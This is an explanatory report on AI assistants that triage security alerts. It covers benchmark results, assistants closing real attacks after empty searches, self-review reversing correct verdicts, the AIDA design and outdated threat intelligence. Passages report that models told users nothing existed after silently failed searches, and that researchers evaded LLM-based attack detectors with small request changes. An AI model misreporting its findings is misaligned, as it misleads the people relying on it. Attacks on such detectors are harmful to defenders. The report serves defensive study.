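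A simpler model, which gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed much more accurate in the test week, when 98.3% of its high-confidence benign verdicts were correct. But it would have closed only 21.8% of the benign alerts, compared with 64.8% for the reasoning system. The paper's test results contradict CrowdStrike's August 2026 summary, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, which presents the reasoning system's extra closures as a gain "at the same high precision".

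Khanna and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on 1,000 of the alerts, without training the models for the task. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the analysts on 66.6% of them, slightly more than the untrained Nemotron model. Opus identified only 47.0% of the malicious alerts, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Nearly half the alerts that Opus labeled benign were malicious. Stronger models have since been released, so these scores do not show the best that general-purpose models can do now.

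The comparison also favors a model that knows the company's data. The models judged a written record of each alert, including scores and prevalence figures from CrowdStrike's own software, instead of investigating with tools. In an early experiment, an automatic search for better instructions produced a prompt with many numeric cutoffs, such as calling an alert benign if its prevalence was at least 70. With that prompt and no training, the Nemotron model reached 87.5% on the validation data, close to the fully trained system's 87.7%. The researchers rejected the prompt because its rules were brittle and its explanations didn't help analysts. Still, the result suggests that much of the trained model's advantage came from learning how CrowdStrike's fields relate to its analysts' decisions.

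In February 2025, CrowdStrike announced that its Charlotte AI Detection Triage worked with "over 98% accuracy". This is higher than the 82.6% in the research paper, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the systems may differ and a product can decline to judge difficult alerts. To interpret the 98%, a buyer needs to know which alerts it covers and how many of the errors were missed attacks. The same is true of Elastic's 92% figure for its own SOC.

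#### Agreement with analysts is not the same as truth

CrowdStrike's test measured accuracy as agreement with human analysts. If an analyst had closed an alert about a real attack as harmless, a model that recognized the attack would be marked wrong, and a model trained on many such mistakes would learn to repeat them. Agreement can also understate a model's ability when analysts knew something that the record left out, such as what the computer's owner told them by phone.

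*REFINE*, a study from Baidu, states that its labels are the daily decisions of analysts in a company's SOC, which reflect the company's own priorities and tolerance for risk. The right decision can also change over time. An address that analysts once escalated may become safe to dismiss after the company blocks it at its firewall, even though it is still just as malicious.

Baidu's system revises its written triage instructions until it misses no threats in 100 past alerts, then applies them to 150 later ones. In tests on four kinds of alert, the system caught every threat in three of the later sets, but recall fell to 80.7% in the fourth. One of the later sets contained only five threats, too few to say much about recall. As at CrowdStrike, the system did not always meet the same standard on new alerts as it had on past ones.

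### Do benchmark results carry over to a working SOC?

*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, is the best-known criticism of security benchmarks. It reviews four benchmarks from Microsoft, Meta and the Rochester Institute of Technology, and concludes that none of them measures what matters to defenders. SentinelOne sells AI for SOCs, so it has an interest in how buyers judge such products, but much of the criticism is easy to verify.

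One complaint is that the benchmarks' data is too tidy. Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, which SentinelLABS considers the most realistic of the four, has 44 days of logs from one fictional company and covers eight well-studied attacks. A real SOC may have several cloud providers, badly configured sensors and half the relevant information in emails. Another complaint is that the benchmarks consist of isolated questions with the evidence supplied, while analysts have to decide what to ask and where to look. SentinelLABS also objects that language models often write the questions or grade the answers, and that the grader sometimes comes from the same company as the model under test.

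SentinelLABS did not review SIABench, but some of these objections apply to it. Each triage scenario comes with the right traffic recording, and one of the two collections dates from 2017. For their longer investigations, Jajodia and colleagues anticipated several of the problems. They reworded the scenarios and renamed files so that models would be less likely to recall published solutions. They also rewrote leading questions, changing "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" to a question about whether there was any evidence of a port scan.

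Jajodia and colleagues also tested the models on exercises published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 15. These results are reassuring, but none of the exercises was a triage task. The triage alerts come from public collections that the models may have seen in training, and the example printed in the paper still has its original date and addresses. The researchers concede that guided questions do not capture an expert's open-ended work. They argue that junior analysts mostly do guided work and that a model should match a junior analyst first.

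In other benchmarks from 2026, the assistant has to find its own evidence, and it does worse. In ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues found that each of the five strategies tested missed at least 40.4% of attack-related alerts. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on computers that attackers had compromised, and used three models as graders to reduce the bias of any one. The tested models reliably found the problems that alerts pointed to but struggled to find others.

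Some tests are too small to support any conclusion. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a language model had perfect precision and recall on six synthetic alerts, while fixed rules had a recall of 0.75. The difference in recall is one attack. The survey still concludes that language models can reduce missed detections.

#### Attacks that the system has not seen before

Testing on known attacks is a more serious problem than untidy logs, because a SOC most needs help with attacks it has not prepared for. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) used web requests instead of SOC alerts, training detectors on six of seven attack families and testing them on the one left out. The hardest case was path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file path to reach restricted files. Across ten training runs, a detector based on the language model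 ModernBERT rated 37% to 60% of these attacks less than 5% likely to be malicious. When also trained on path traversal, it escalated nearly all of the same requests.

Jev and Clef, two commercial models used without further training, did much better. They escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family and no more than 5% of harmless requests. Their makers have not disclosed the training data, so the attacks may not have been new to the models.

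Canale's simulation shows a similar drop. One detection method caught 97% of the attack types available when Canale tuned its rules, but only 30% of the types Canale wrote afterward. The full system with Gemini 4 detected 17% of attacks of new types. Most of the missed attacks never reached the language model, so a better model could not have caught them.

A benchmark can also contain an accidental clue to the right answer. In the web data that Kisielewicz and colleagues used, the test software sent every attack in the same form of request, so a classifier that never saw the attack text could separate attacks from ordinary traffic perfectly. After the researchers inserted the attacks into real browsing requests, the classifier did no better than chance. They also replaced the attacks in recent exploit requests with legitimate values, and Jev still escalated 37% of these harmless copies. High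 recall on the exploits therefore came partly from the form of the requests.

### Does the same alert get the same verdict twice?

SentinelLABS also criticizes benchmarks for reporting a single run. Jajodia and colleagues repeated their longer investigations three times, but only with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now dated. Scores varied little for most tasks. GPT-4o's scores varied more on the harder tasks, where a single wrong command could change the rest of the investigation. Jajodia and colleagues did not report repeated runs for the triage scenarios.

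Newer models are not necessarily more repeatable. In Canale's test, a small Gemini model gave each of the 169 alerts the same verdict when it ran a second time at temperature zero, but Gemini 4, which reasons before it answers, did not always repeat its verdicts at that setting.

Khanna and colleagues found that training can make a model more consistent. At the start of one training stage, the model gave the correct verdict in every sample for about half of the alerts, and by the end it did so for about three quarters. It was still wrong every time on a small group of alerts. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not correct those errors, and the agreement between runs could make the wrong verdicts look more trustworthy.

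Inconsistency can even help a SOC catch an attack. Kisielewicz and colleagues searched for small changes that would get a malicious request past each model. They succeeded with 43% of attacks against Jev, but when they sent those requests again, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers. Clef gave the same answer every time, so the 26% of attacks that got past it kept getting past it.

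## Why do assistants close alerts that are real attacks?

A test score measures how often an assistant misses attacks, but explaining the misses requires a record of what the assistant searched for and found. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues analyzed 6,235 such records from the ALERT-BENCH test environment, where GPT-4.1 triaged the same 1,247 alerts using each of five investigation strategies.

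The alerts come from four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack that produced 225 of them. The attacker searched a web server for hidden directories (126 alerts) and looked for weaknesses in WordPress, a system for running websites (94). The attacker also scanned for network services (3) and gained administrator rights (2). Most of the 1,022 harmless alerts recorded successful email logins or routine network events.

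An assistant in ALERT-BENCH starts with one alert and has to find everything else itself, whereas Jajodia and colleagues supplied the relevant traffic recording with each alert. It must then either escalate the alert or close it, with no option to answer "uncertain". The published scores imply the following counts:

| Strategy | Procedure | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
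|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | The model makes up to three tool calls and then decides. | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | The model uses each result to choose its next search, up to five calls. | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | ReAct runs three times independently, and the majority verdict wins. | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | The model investigates, criticizes its own decision and revises it. | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | The model writes questions that test its decision, answers them and revises the decision. | 158 | 69 |

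Even the best strategy, Direct-Prompt, closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. It also used the fewest tokens, about 5,100 per alert. CoVe used about 33,400 tokens per alert and closed 70.2% of the attack alerts.

### Treating an empty search as good news

ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The gap was similar for Self-Refine (96.2% and 37.6%) and a little smaller for Direct-Prompt (80.0% and 27.6%). For harmless alerts, the closing rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether any search returned a record.

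An empty result shows only that nothing matched the query. The time window may have been too narrow, or the SIEM may never have received the relevant log. None of the five strategies checked whether the model had searched enough before it closed an alert.

Taking an empty search as a sign that an alert is harmless is usually correct, which makes the habit hard to notice. Across the five strategies, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct closures (82%) and 211 missed attacks. The share of correct closures would be higher in a SOC where attacks are much rarer than in this test.

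Searching for longer did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. Some attacks may leave few traces, so the empty searches may partly reflect harder cases rather than cause the errors. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct performed about equally well on the 120 attack alerts where both found records, escalating 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall partly because its searches came back empty much more often.

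Empty searches explain only some of the missed attacks. The five strategies wrongly closed attack alerts 602 times in total, and in 391 of those cases the model had retrieved at least one record.

#### Why a search can wrongly return nothing

A query can fail without an error message if it uses a term that the system being searched does not recognize. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in commercial data services outside security. One service for finding people returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", and reported both searches as successful.

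Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary tasks that led to such searches. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models tried a different value only 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs, they told the user that nothing existed, although most answers included some hedging. Listing the accepted values in the tool's definition worked best, reducing failures on one field from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used.

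A SOC could do the same for fields with a fixed set of values, such as event types or machine names. A list cannot cover web addresses or file names, which are unlimited, so the assistant could instead repeat those searches with fewer conditions. If the broader search finds plenty of records, the log is available, and the problem may be a condition that the assistant removed.

An assistant can also miss evidence by searching a log that the SOC does not have. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reconstructed intrusions while varying which logs were available. In one case, endpoint records showed that a web server process had created a suspicious file. The agent found these records when all the logs were available. When the researchers removed the network logs but kept the endpoint records, the agent searched a web-access log that was no longer there and never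 retrieved the endpoint records.

Newer models are better at finding evidence, but they still miss some of it. With full logs, GPT-6-Astra retrieved sufficient evidence for 80.3% of the attack actions that the logs could establish, compared with 59.0% for MiniMax-M3. The average for eleven models across seven logging conditions was 44.3%. These figures measure how completely the agents reconstructed an attack. They don't give a rate of missed attacks, because an agent that finds half of an intruder's actions may still escalate the alert.

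Sometimes the logs an assistant can search contain no evidence of a real attack. Wang and colleagues calculated that full logs could establish 97.3% of the attack actions in their main test, but network logs alone could establish only 37.3%. For an assistant limited to network logs, an empty search is therefore very weak evidence that no attack happened.

### Reviewing its own decision

Asking a model to check its work added more errors than it corrected in both strategies that relied on it. Self-Refine corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors, and CoVe corrected 25 errors but introduced 132.

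Self-Refine's review mostly added needless escalations, which rose from 8 to 65, while missed attacks rose only from 109 to 115. CoVe's review was much more dangerous because it reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67, out of 225.

Tsegai and colleagues attribute the problem to the model reviewing its decision in the same conversation that produced it. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted those it already had. If they are right about the cause, a review in a fresh session should work better.

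Evidence from outside security that models review better in a fresh session is weak. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Song had previously reported a significant advantage for fresh sessions, based on the first of several runs.

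Using a different model for one of the reviews may help more. In Song's experiment, one fresh review by the original model and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the benefit may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than just from combining different models.

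*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a larger difference between reviewers on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rejected 35% of its own correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b, from a different model family, rejected 2% of those same answers. Both reviewers saw only the problem and the end of the solution, so hiding most of the reasoning did not stop Gemini from rejecting its own correct work. This was a small pilot on problems with numerical answers, which are easier to check than a verdict on an alert. Still, a SOC that adds a review step should measure how many correct decisions the step reverses as well as how many errors it catches.

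### Closing takes no more work than escalating

The five strategies made about as many tool calls before closing an alert as before escalating it (0.86 to 1.25 times as many). A careful investigator would want more evidence before closing, because a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

Four of the five strategies also averaged fewer searches that returned records before closing an alert than before escalating one. CoVe averaged 1.68 such searches before closing and 2.55 before escalating, while ReAct averaged 0.92 and 1.24. Some of this difference may arise because a harmless event often has fewer related records to find. But the strategies had no rule requiring a more complete investigation before closing an alert.

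Google's triage agent stops early on alerts that it first rates as low risk, so an attack that looks minor will get less investigation than one that looks serious.

### AIDA: making it harder to close an alert

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to address the failures they found in the traces. It works in rounds:

1. A model called the Strategist chooses up to five searches. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs them and retries temporary failures.
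2. The Strategist commits to a claim that the alert is an attack or harmless, cites its evidence and gives its confidence. If it has used all its searches, it must commit on the evidence it has.
3. The Adversary checks this claim against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the claim or that a specific piece of evidence is missing, but it can't run searches.
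4. The Judge weighs the claim, the objection and the evidence. It then closes the alert, escalates it or asks for another round, but it must decide by the third.

The Judge is a model instructed to escalate an alert only when there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can close an alert only when there is a positive explanation of why the activity is harmless, or when the investigation is complete enough to justify closing. Failing to find related threat events is not sufficient. The Judge still has to decide what counts as complete.

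The Investigation Ledger holds the alert, the evidence, each claim and objection, any request for another round, and the final decision. The software can add entries to the ledger but never overwrites existing ones. The Executor records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed to run.

That last distinction should help prevent errors. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that almost all the variation in how often agents made up a value came from whether the tool explicitly reported its failure. The ledger makes such failures explicit, but it doesn't reveal a search that ran without error but used the wrong name or time window.

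In one alert from the test, a user had logged in to an email server from an internal address, and the Strategist found seven successful logins in three minutes. It classified this as an attack with 95% confidence, on the grounds that the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary produced the counterargument that an email program reconnecting would create the same pattern, and that the ledger contained no failed logins and no login from outside. The Judge accepted this and closed the alert, which was harmless.

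#### Results and cost

AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, but this figure is a poor guide to the workload in a real SOC because 18% of the alerts in the test came from the attack. With the same error rates on 10,000 alerts, including 50 attack alerts, AIDA would escalate 48 or 49 of the attack alerts and about 117 harmless ones.

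AIDA also made more tool calls before closing an alert (4.79 on average) than before escalating one (2.27). It retrieved at least some records for every attack alert before making a final decision. Only ten attack investigations included a search that returned no records, and AIDA wrongly closed four of those ten.

With GPT-4.1, AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, while the cheapest of the five strategies cost 1.6 cents. Processing 10,000 alerts would cost about $1,090 with AIDA and $160 with the cheapest strategy. The difference is small compared with analysts' wages, but a SOC would want to know whether it needs all of AIDA's parts.

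#### Which parts of AIDA help?

The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times in the main test, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had recommended escalating. It never escalated a real attack that the Strategist had recommended closing, and no investigation went to a second round. The Judge's review therefore reduced needless escalations, but the entire drop in missed attacks came from the Strategist.

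Tsegai and colleagues also ran versions of AIDA with some roles removed, using 300 alerts that included 54 from the attack. The counts below follow from their published scores:

| Version | Attack alerts closed, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 | F1 score | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
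| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The full system did significantly better than the version without a Judge, in which the Adversary made the final decision. This is good evidence that the model raising objections should not also make that decision. The other differences from the full system were small enough to be due to chance, so the test did not establish that adding the Adversary to a Strategist and Judge improves results, although it more than doubled the number of tokens.

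The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. It did much better than ReAct, a similar method that also chooses up to five searches one at a time. A likely reason is its instructions, which tell the model that missing an attack is worse than escalating needlessly, and that it should try other search terms and time windows when it finds little. They also state that a lack of related events doesn't show that an alert is harmless, and that for a scan, the alert's own content may be the only sign of an attack.

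The experiments don't separate the effect of these instructions from the effects of the ledger and the required claim. But instructions are easy to change, so a SOC could test similar ones in its existing assistant before building a system with several agents.

#### How far do the results carry over?

ALERT-BENCH's main test was unusually easy in one respect, because two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have done better than AIDA, missing five attack alerts and escalating no harmless ones. The script would be useless in a SOC where ordinary visitors also trigger web errors. The test therefore shows that the five strategies missed fairly obvious signs, but it doesn't show that AIDA can distinguish web errors caused by a scan from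 those caused by a broken link.

AIDA may also have had an advantage in the final tests, because Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same staged attack. They stopped changing the design before those tests and later tried it on a sample from a second attack in the same collection, which included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in that sample and escalated two harmless ones. The alert it missed was about a web address that appeared only once in a longer scan. The Strategist searched for that exact address and found only the original alert, and the other two roles agreed to close it.

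The main test provides little evidence about the later stages of an intrusion. AIDA missed all three service-scanning alerts and one of the two alerts about gaining administrator rights, which is usually more serious than a scan. Three of its seven misses had log lines that also appeared in harmless activity, apart from the time and process number, so a better model could not have identified them from the alert alone.

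An assistant can miss an alert and still catch the attack, especially when the attack is a directory search or WordPress scan, which produces many alerts. Some SOCs would also deliberately close an alert about an unsuccessful scan. So although the 40.4% figure is good evidence of faulty investigation, it probably overstates how many separate attacks would go unnoticed.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models are likely to investigate better. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested several on BOTS v1, a SOC investigation exercise, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. The exercise is public, so the models may have seen its answers in training. Tsegai and colleagues ran the five original strategies only with GPT-4.1, so it is still unknown how often current models would make the same mistakes.

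### Missing local knowledge

An assistant can search every log correctly and still lack the information that explains an alert. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners who had used language models. One manager's model kept flagging the organization's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night, and the model lacked the information that the organization had scheduled them.

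The assistant in the university SOC studied by Banstola and colleagues had a similar problem with Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer reachable from the internet through Cloudflare's network. It marked 15 tunnel alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed them all as benign. The analysts knew that students ran their own devices on the network and that tunnels were common there. Banstola and colleagues attribute the uncertain verdicts to "a missing prior, not a reasoning failure", meaning the assistant lacked information on how often such alerts were harmless.

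In both cases the assistant was too suspicious, which wastes time but leaves the alert open, so no attack was missed. The same lack of local knowledge could also lead an assistant to close an alert about a real intrusion. For example, a login to a payroll system with the right password during office hours may look normal in the logs, but a colleague might know that the account's owner is on leave. Neither study measured how often this happens, so the evidence that missing local knowledge causes wrong closures is much weaker than the evidence about empty searches.

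The backups and the tunnels also need different remedies. The SOC can write down its backup schedule, and Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving AIDA access to such records, including approved maintenance and the purpose of each machine. Most tunnels are harmless, and an assistant could estimate the proportion from past tickets if analysts had recorded why they closed each one.

An assistant can miss an attack if it applies local knowledge too broadly. An intruder can also set up a Cloudflare tunnel or copy data at night, so an instruction to close every tunnel alert would close alerts about an intruder's tunnel too. It would be safer to have the assistant check, before closing an alert, that the device belongs to a student, or that a nightly transfer comes from the backup account and goes to the usual destination.

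About half of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed blamed unreliable output on poor context, and some said that SOCs were failing to give their models the right data. These practitioners are experts in security, not language models, so they may have underestimated the models' own faults. But poor context would also be a problem for AIDA, whose Judge is supposed to close an alert only with a positive explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation. The logs in ALERT-BENCH often had enough context to explain a harmless login, but logs in a SOC with many benign triggers often would not. AIDA would then have to escalate many more harmless alerts or close them after a thorough search of the wrong places.

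## What happens when threat intelligence is out of date or misleading?

An assistant can search the right logs and still misjudge an alert because its threat intelligence is wrong. Much of this intelligence consists of indicators, which are technical traces linked to an attack, such as an IP address, a domain or a file's hash (a short code computed from its contents). Indicators are based on past observations, so they may be out of date when the assistant uses them. An old "malicious" label can raise a false alarm about a harmless website, and a "clean" result may only mean that nobody has reported the attacker's new address yet.

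### How indicators age

Attackers can replace some indicators quickly. According to *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), an attacker can change a file's hash in under an hour by recompiling the program, and can rent a new server in a day or two. Redesigning the attack itself can take months. In *Optimizing IOC Retention Time*, the network security company Netresec cites research showing that attackers use most command servers for five days or less. It suggests monitoring an IP address for a couple of weeks after the last sighting, and a domain perhaps a little longer.

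Once an attacker stops using an IP address, the internet provider may assign it to an ordinary customer. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagner and colleagues, 2018) warns that still blocking the address then harms that customer. Domains also change hands, and owners clean up hacked web servers. In each case the old report may have been accurate at the time.

A file hash lasts longer because it keeps referring to the same contents, but antivirus companies change their verdicts on those contents. *Maat* (2020) compared VirusTotal's results for a large set of Android apps on two dates two weeks apart in April 2019. Every scanner's verdict stayed the same for only 15% of the apps, and at least three verdicts changed for 23.4%. One changed verdict among dozens rarely matters, but it can if a SOC uses a cutoff, such as treating a file as malicious when ten scanners flag it.

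Verdicts can become less accurate over time. *LAMDA* (2025) rechecked 794 malicious Android apps from 2024. Detection had weakened for 319 of them, improved for 74 and stayed the same for 401. An assistant that looks up old malware may therefore find fewer warnings than an analyst would have found when it was new.

### How late and incomplete are the feeds?

The best recent evidence on delay comes from *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched almost a year of traffic records from several government networks for indicators from two leading commercial feeds, covering the 50 days before and after each indicator's publication. For 81% of the indicators that appeared in the traffic, all the activity came before publication. Another 1.2% appeared only afterward. For one vendor, activity peaked about 30 days before customers received the indicator.

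Bouwman and colleagues could not check whether each match was a real attack, and over 99% of the matched indicators came from one vendor. Attackers may also have kept using some of the addresses against other targets. Still, a SOC that looks up an address once, when the alert arrives, would often have found nothing. To catch matches that appear later, it would need to keep its logs for at least a month and search them again as new indicators come in.

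Delay can matter even more just after a software flaw is disclosed. Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, followed six critical flaws from 2023 across 16 providers of threat intelligence. For a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program, the first indicators appeared 30 days after disclosure, compared with two to 12 days for the other five flaws. The first MOVEit batch contained 44% of the 149 addresses that the providers eventually listed, and five days later they had listed 98%. An assistant could therefore have judged an address harmless one day and malicious five days later, with no change in the evidence from the SOC's own network.

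Feeds also differ greatly in what they contain. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an overlap of 2.5–4.0% between two leading paid feeds for the attackers they tracked. *A different cup of TI?* (2020) found that when both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it a month after the first on average. With so little overlap, an indicator's absence from a second feed is weak evidence that the first feed was wrong.

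Public feeds have similar gaps. *TIBlender* (2026) collected indicators from social media for 31 days and compared them with six public feeds. Each feed lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the indicators, though some of those missing may have been mistakes that the feeds' curators would have rejected. Of the 1,126 indicators that did appear in a feed, the social media system found only 18.7% before the feeds did, so social media is better at filling gaps than at giving earlier warning.

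#### What did the assistant look up?

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, investigated how these gaps arise. They sent harmless programs that behaved suspiciously to 30 security vendors. Each program contacted a unique web address when it ran, so the researchers could see who had analyzed it and who had received the results. Two thirds of the vendors analyzed the programs, usually within half an hour, but only 17% shared what they extracted, often after hours or days.

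The number of detections depended heavily on the type of indicator. An average of 27.5 scanners flagged the program itself, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted, and about one flagged the domain. An assistant that starts from a network alert may have only the domain, so it would find about one detection instead of the 27 or so it would find with the file. The university's SteamCleanup ticket had a similar gap between the domain and its IP address. A low count for an address or domain is therefore much weaker evidence of harmlessness than a low count for a file.

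Attackers also try to keep the count low. Galloway and colleagues found over 800 programs uploaded to VirusTotal within 90 days in early 2025 that contained addresses or links specific to the sandboxes vendors use to run suspicious files. Malware that detects a sandbox can avoid malicious actions there. When the researchers imitated this evasion, the number of vendors that received the extracted intelligence fell by 25%.

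### The 3CX compromise

In March 2023, customers of the phone software company 3CX received an update to its desktop app that contained malware. Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* puts the number of organizations using the app at more than 600,000. The update came from 3CX and carried its digital signature, which normally shows that software is authentic. The attackers had broken into 3CX before it signed the app, so the signature was genuine even though the software was malicious.

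Security tools caught the malware in 3CX's app a week before the public knew of it. SentinelOne (2023) reported that its product began detecting many instances of suspicious behavior by the app on March 22 and automatically quarantined the installers. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023) reports that a customer asked on 3CX's forum that day whether others were seeing the alerts. Many customers suspected false positives. On March 29, CrowdStrike reported a probable attack, and 3CX disclosed the compromise the next day.

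Dissent's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious* (2023) relayed a report that 3CX's support team had known of the warnings and taken no action for a week. 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that the company had ignored them. In an email quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, which "gave our app the all clear", so it considered the alert a false positive. He said it checked again a few days later and got the same result, and that such alerts were not unusual for internet phone apps.

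That reasoning was understandable, since the app came from a known company, false alarms about such apps were common, and dozens of scanners had found nothing. But SentinelOne had detected what the app did when it ran, and a clean scan of the file did little to explain that behavior. The second check added almost nothing because it repeated the same lookup. It would have been more useful to find out why the app was downloading icon files from GitHub, which turned out to have data hidden in them.

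The number of customers with the same alert was also ambiguous, because many alerts at once after an update could come from either a faulty detection rule or malware in the update. Elastic warned customers not to add the 3CX alerts to their exception lists, because an exception would have suppressed later alerts too.

People made this mistake, not language models, so the case provides no error rate for assistants. But a triage assistant usually collects the same evidence that misled 3CX, and could have written a convincing report recommending closure. A SOC can guard against this by requiring an explanation of the behavior that triggered the alert before anyone closes it, even if the file has a valid signature and no detections.

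### Scoring indicators by age

Many SOCs remove old indicators after a fixed period, but a gradual score can also show how much confidence to place in an indicator before it expires. MISP, an open-source platform on which organizations share threat intelligence, has offered such scores since 2019. Iklody and colleagues give the formula:

score = base score × (1 − (t / τ)^(1/δ))

The base score, from 0 to 100, reflects the confidence that people assigned to the indicator or its source. The time since the last sighting is t, and the lifetime τ is the age at which the score reaches zero. A larger decay speed δ makes the score drop earlier. When δ is small, the score stays high for most of the lifetime and then drops quickly. When someone reports a new sighting, the score returns to its base value and t resets to zero.

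Iklody and colleagues apply the formula to the address of a hacked web server that spreads malware. They assume a base score of 80 and a lifetime of seven days, because the internet provider gives the server's owner a week to fix it. They want the score to halve after two days, about the time that common blocklists need to take effect. They use a decay speed of 0.55, but this leaves the score at 71.8 after two days. A value of about 1.8 gives the intended result. This is roughly 1 divided by 0.55, so they probably inverted the number by mistake.

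| Time since last sighting | Score with δ = 0.55, as printed | Score with δ = 1.8, which halves it in two days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 day | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| 2 days | 71.8 | 40.1 |
| 4 days | 51.1 | 21.4 |
| 6 days | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 7 days | 0 | 0 |

If a SOC treated an indicator as expired when its score fell below 30, a threshold that appears in an example in MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019), this address would expire after 5.4 days with the printed value and after 3.0 days with the corrected value. Anyone who copies parameters from the paper should plot the curve first.

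Even a well-chosen lifetime won't suit every indicator. In *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019) used sightings of 583,783 phishing links to choose a lifetime of five days. In a two-month simulation, nearly 60% of the removals were correct and 40% came too early. Removing an indicator too early can cause a missed attack, so a SOC might keep expired indicators as investigative leads but stop treating them as proof.

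Attackers also differ in how quickly they abandon their domains. *Adversary Aware IOC Retention* adjusted the lifetime in MISP's formula to suit particular groups. An 18-day-old domain linked to the group APT29 scored 64 with the standard formula and 3.25 with the adjusted one. This adjustment requires knowing who the attacker is, which a SOC rarely knows during triage.

New sightings can also keep an obsolete indicator from expiring. Detection systems can report sightings to MISP automatically, so if an ordinary business takes over a listed address, visits to its website could keep resetting the score. *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024), by MISP's developers at CIRCL in Luxembourg, lists a future improvement that would let reports of false positives lower the score.

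Decay scores don't change the data stored in MISP, and software that queries the platform must request the scores or have MISP leave out expired entries. An assistant whose lookup tool does neither could receive a five-year-old indicator that looks just like a new one. Decay scoring also doesn't help with clean results, because an address nobody has reported has no score.

### Where outdated information enters an assistant

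A stale feed is the easiest source of error to correct, because the SOC can replace it, add another or set expiry rules. The entries usually have dates, but the tool that connects the feed to the assistant may drop them. If the model receives only "malicious", it can't tell whether the report was made this morning or before the address changed hands. The tool should return the dates of the first and last sightings with every verdict, and "no record" instead of "clean" when it finds nothing.

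Software may store a lookup and reuse it for later alerts to save time or fees, so a clean result from the first hours of an attack can persist after the feed has started flagging the threat. Even a new query can return an old verdict. *EMBER2024* (2025) shows that a VirusTotal report gives the dates of a file's first submission and latest analysis. The latest analysis may be months old, and an assistant that doesn't check its date may treat the result as current.

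Assistants also retrieve threat reports, internal articles and closed tickets. A retrieval system usually selects documents by how closely they match the question, so a detailed report from 2022 may rank above a brief correction from last week. Duplicates can also mislead, because a model could treat ten copies of one outdated rule as ten sources that agree. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined 1,853 public collections of YARA rules, which are patterns for recognizing malware, and found that most of the 8.4 million entries were duplicates. It also describes the freshness of these rules as "severely degraded".

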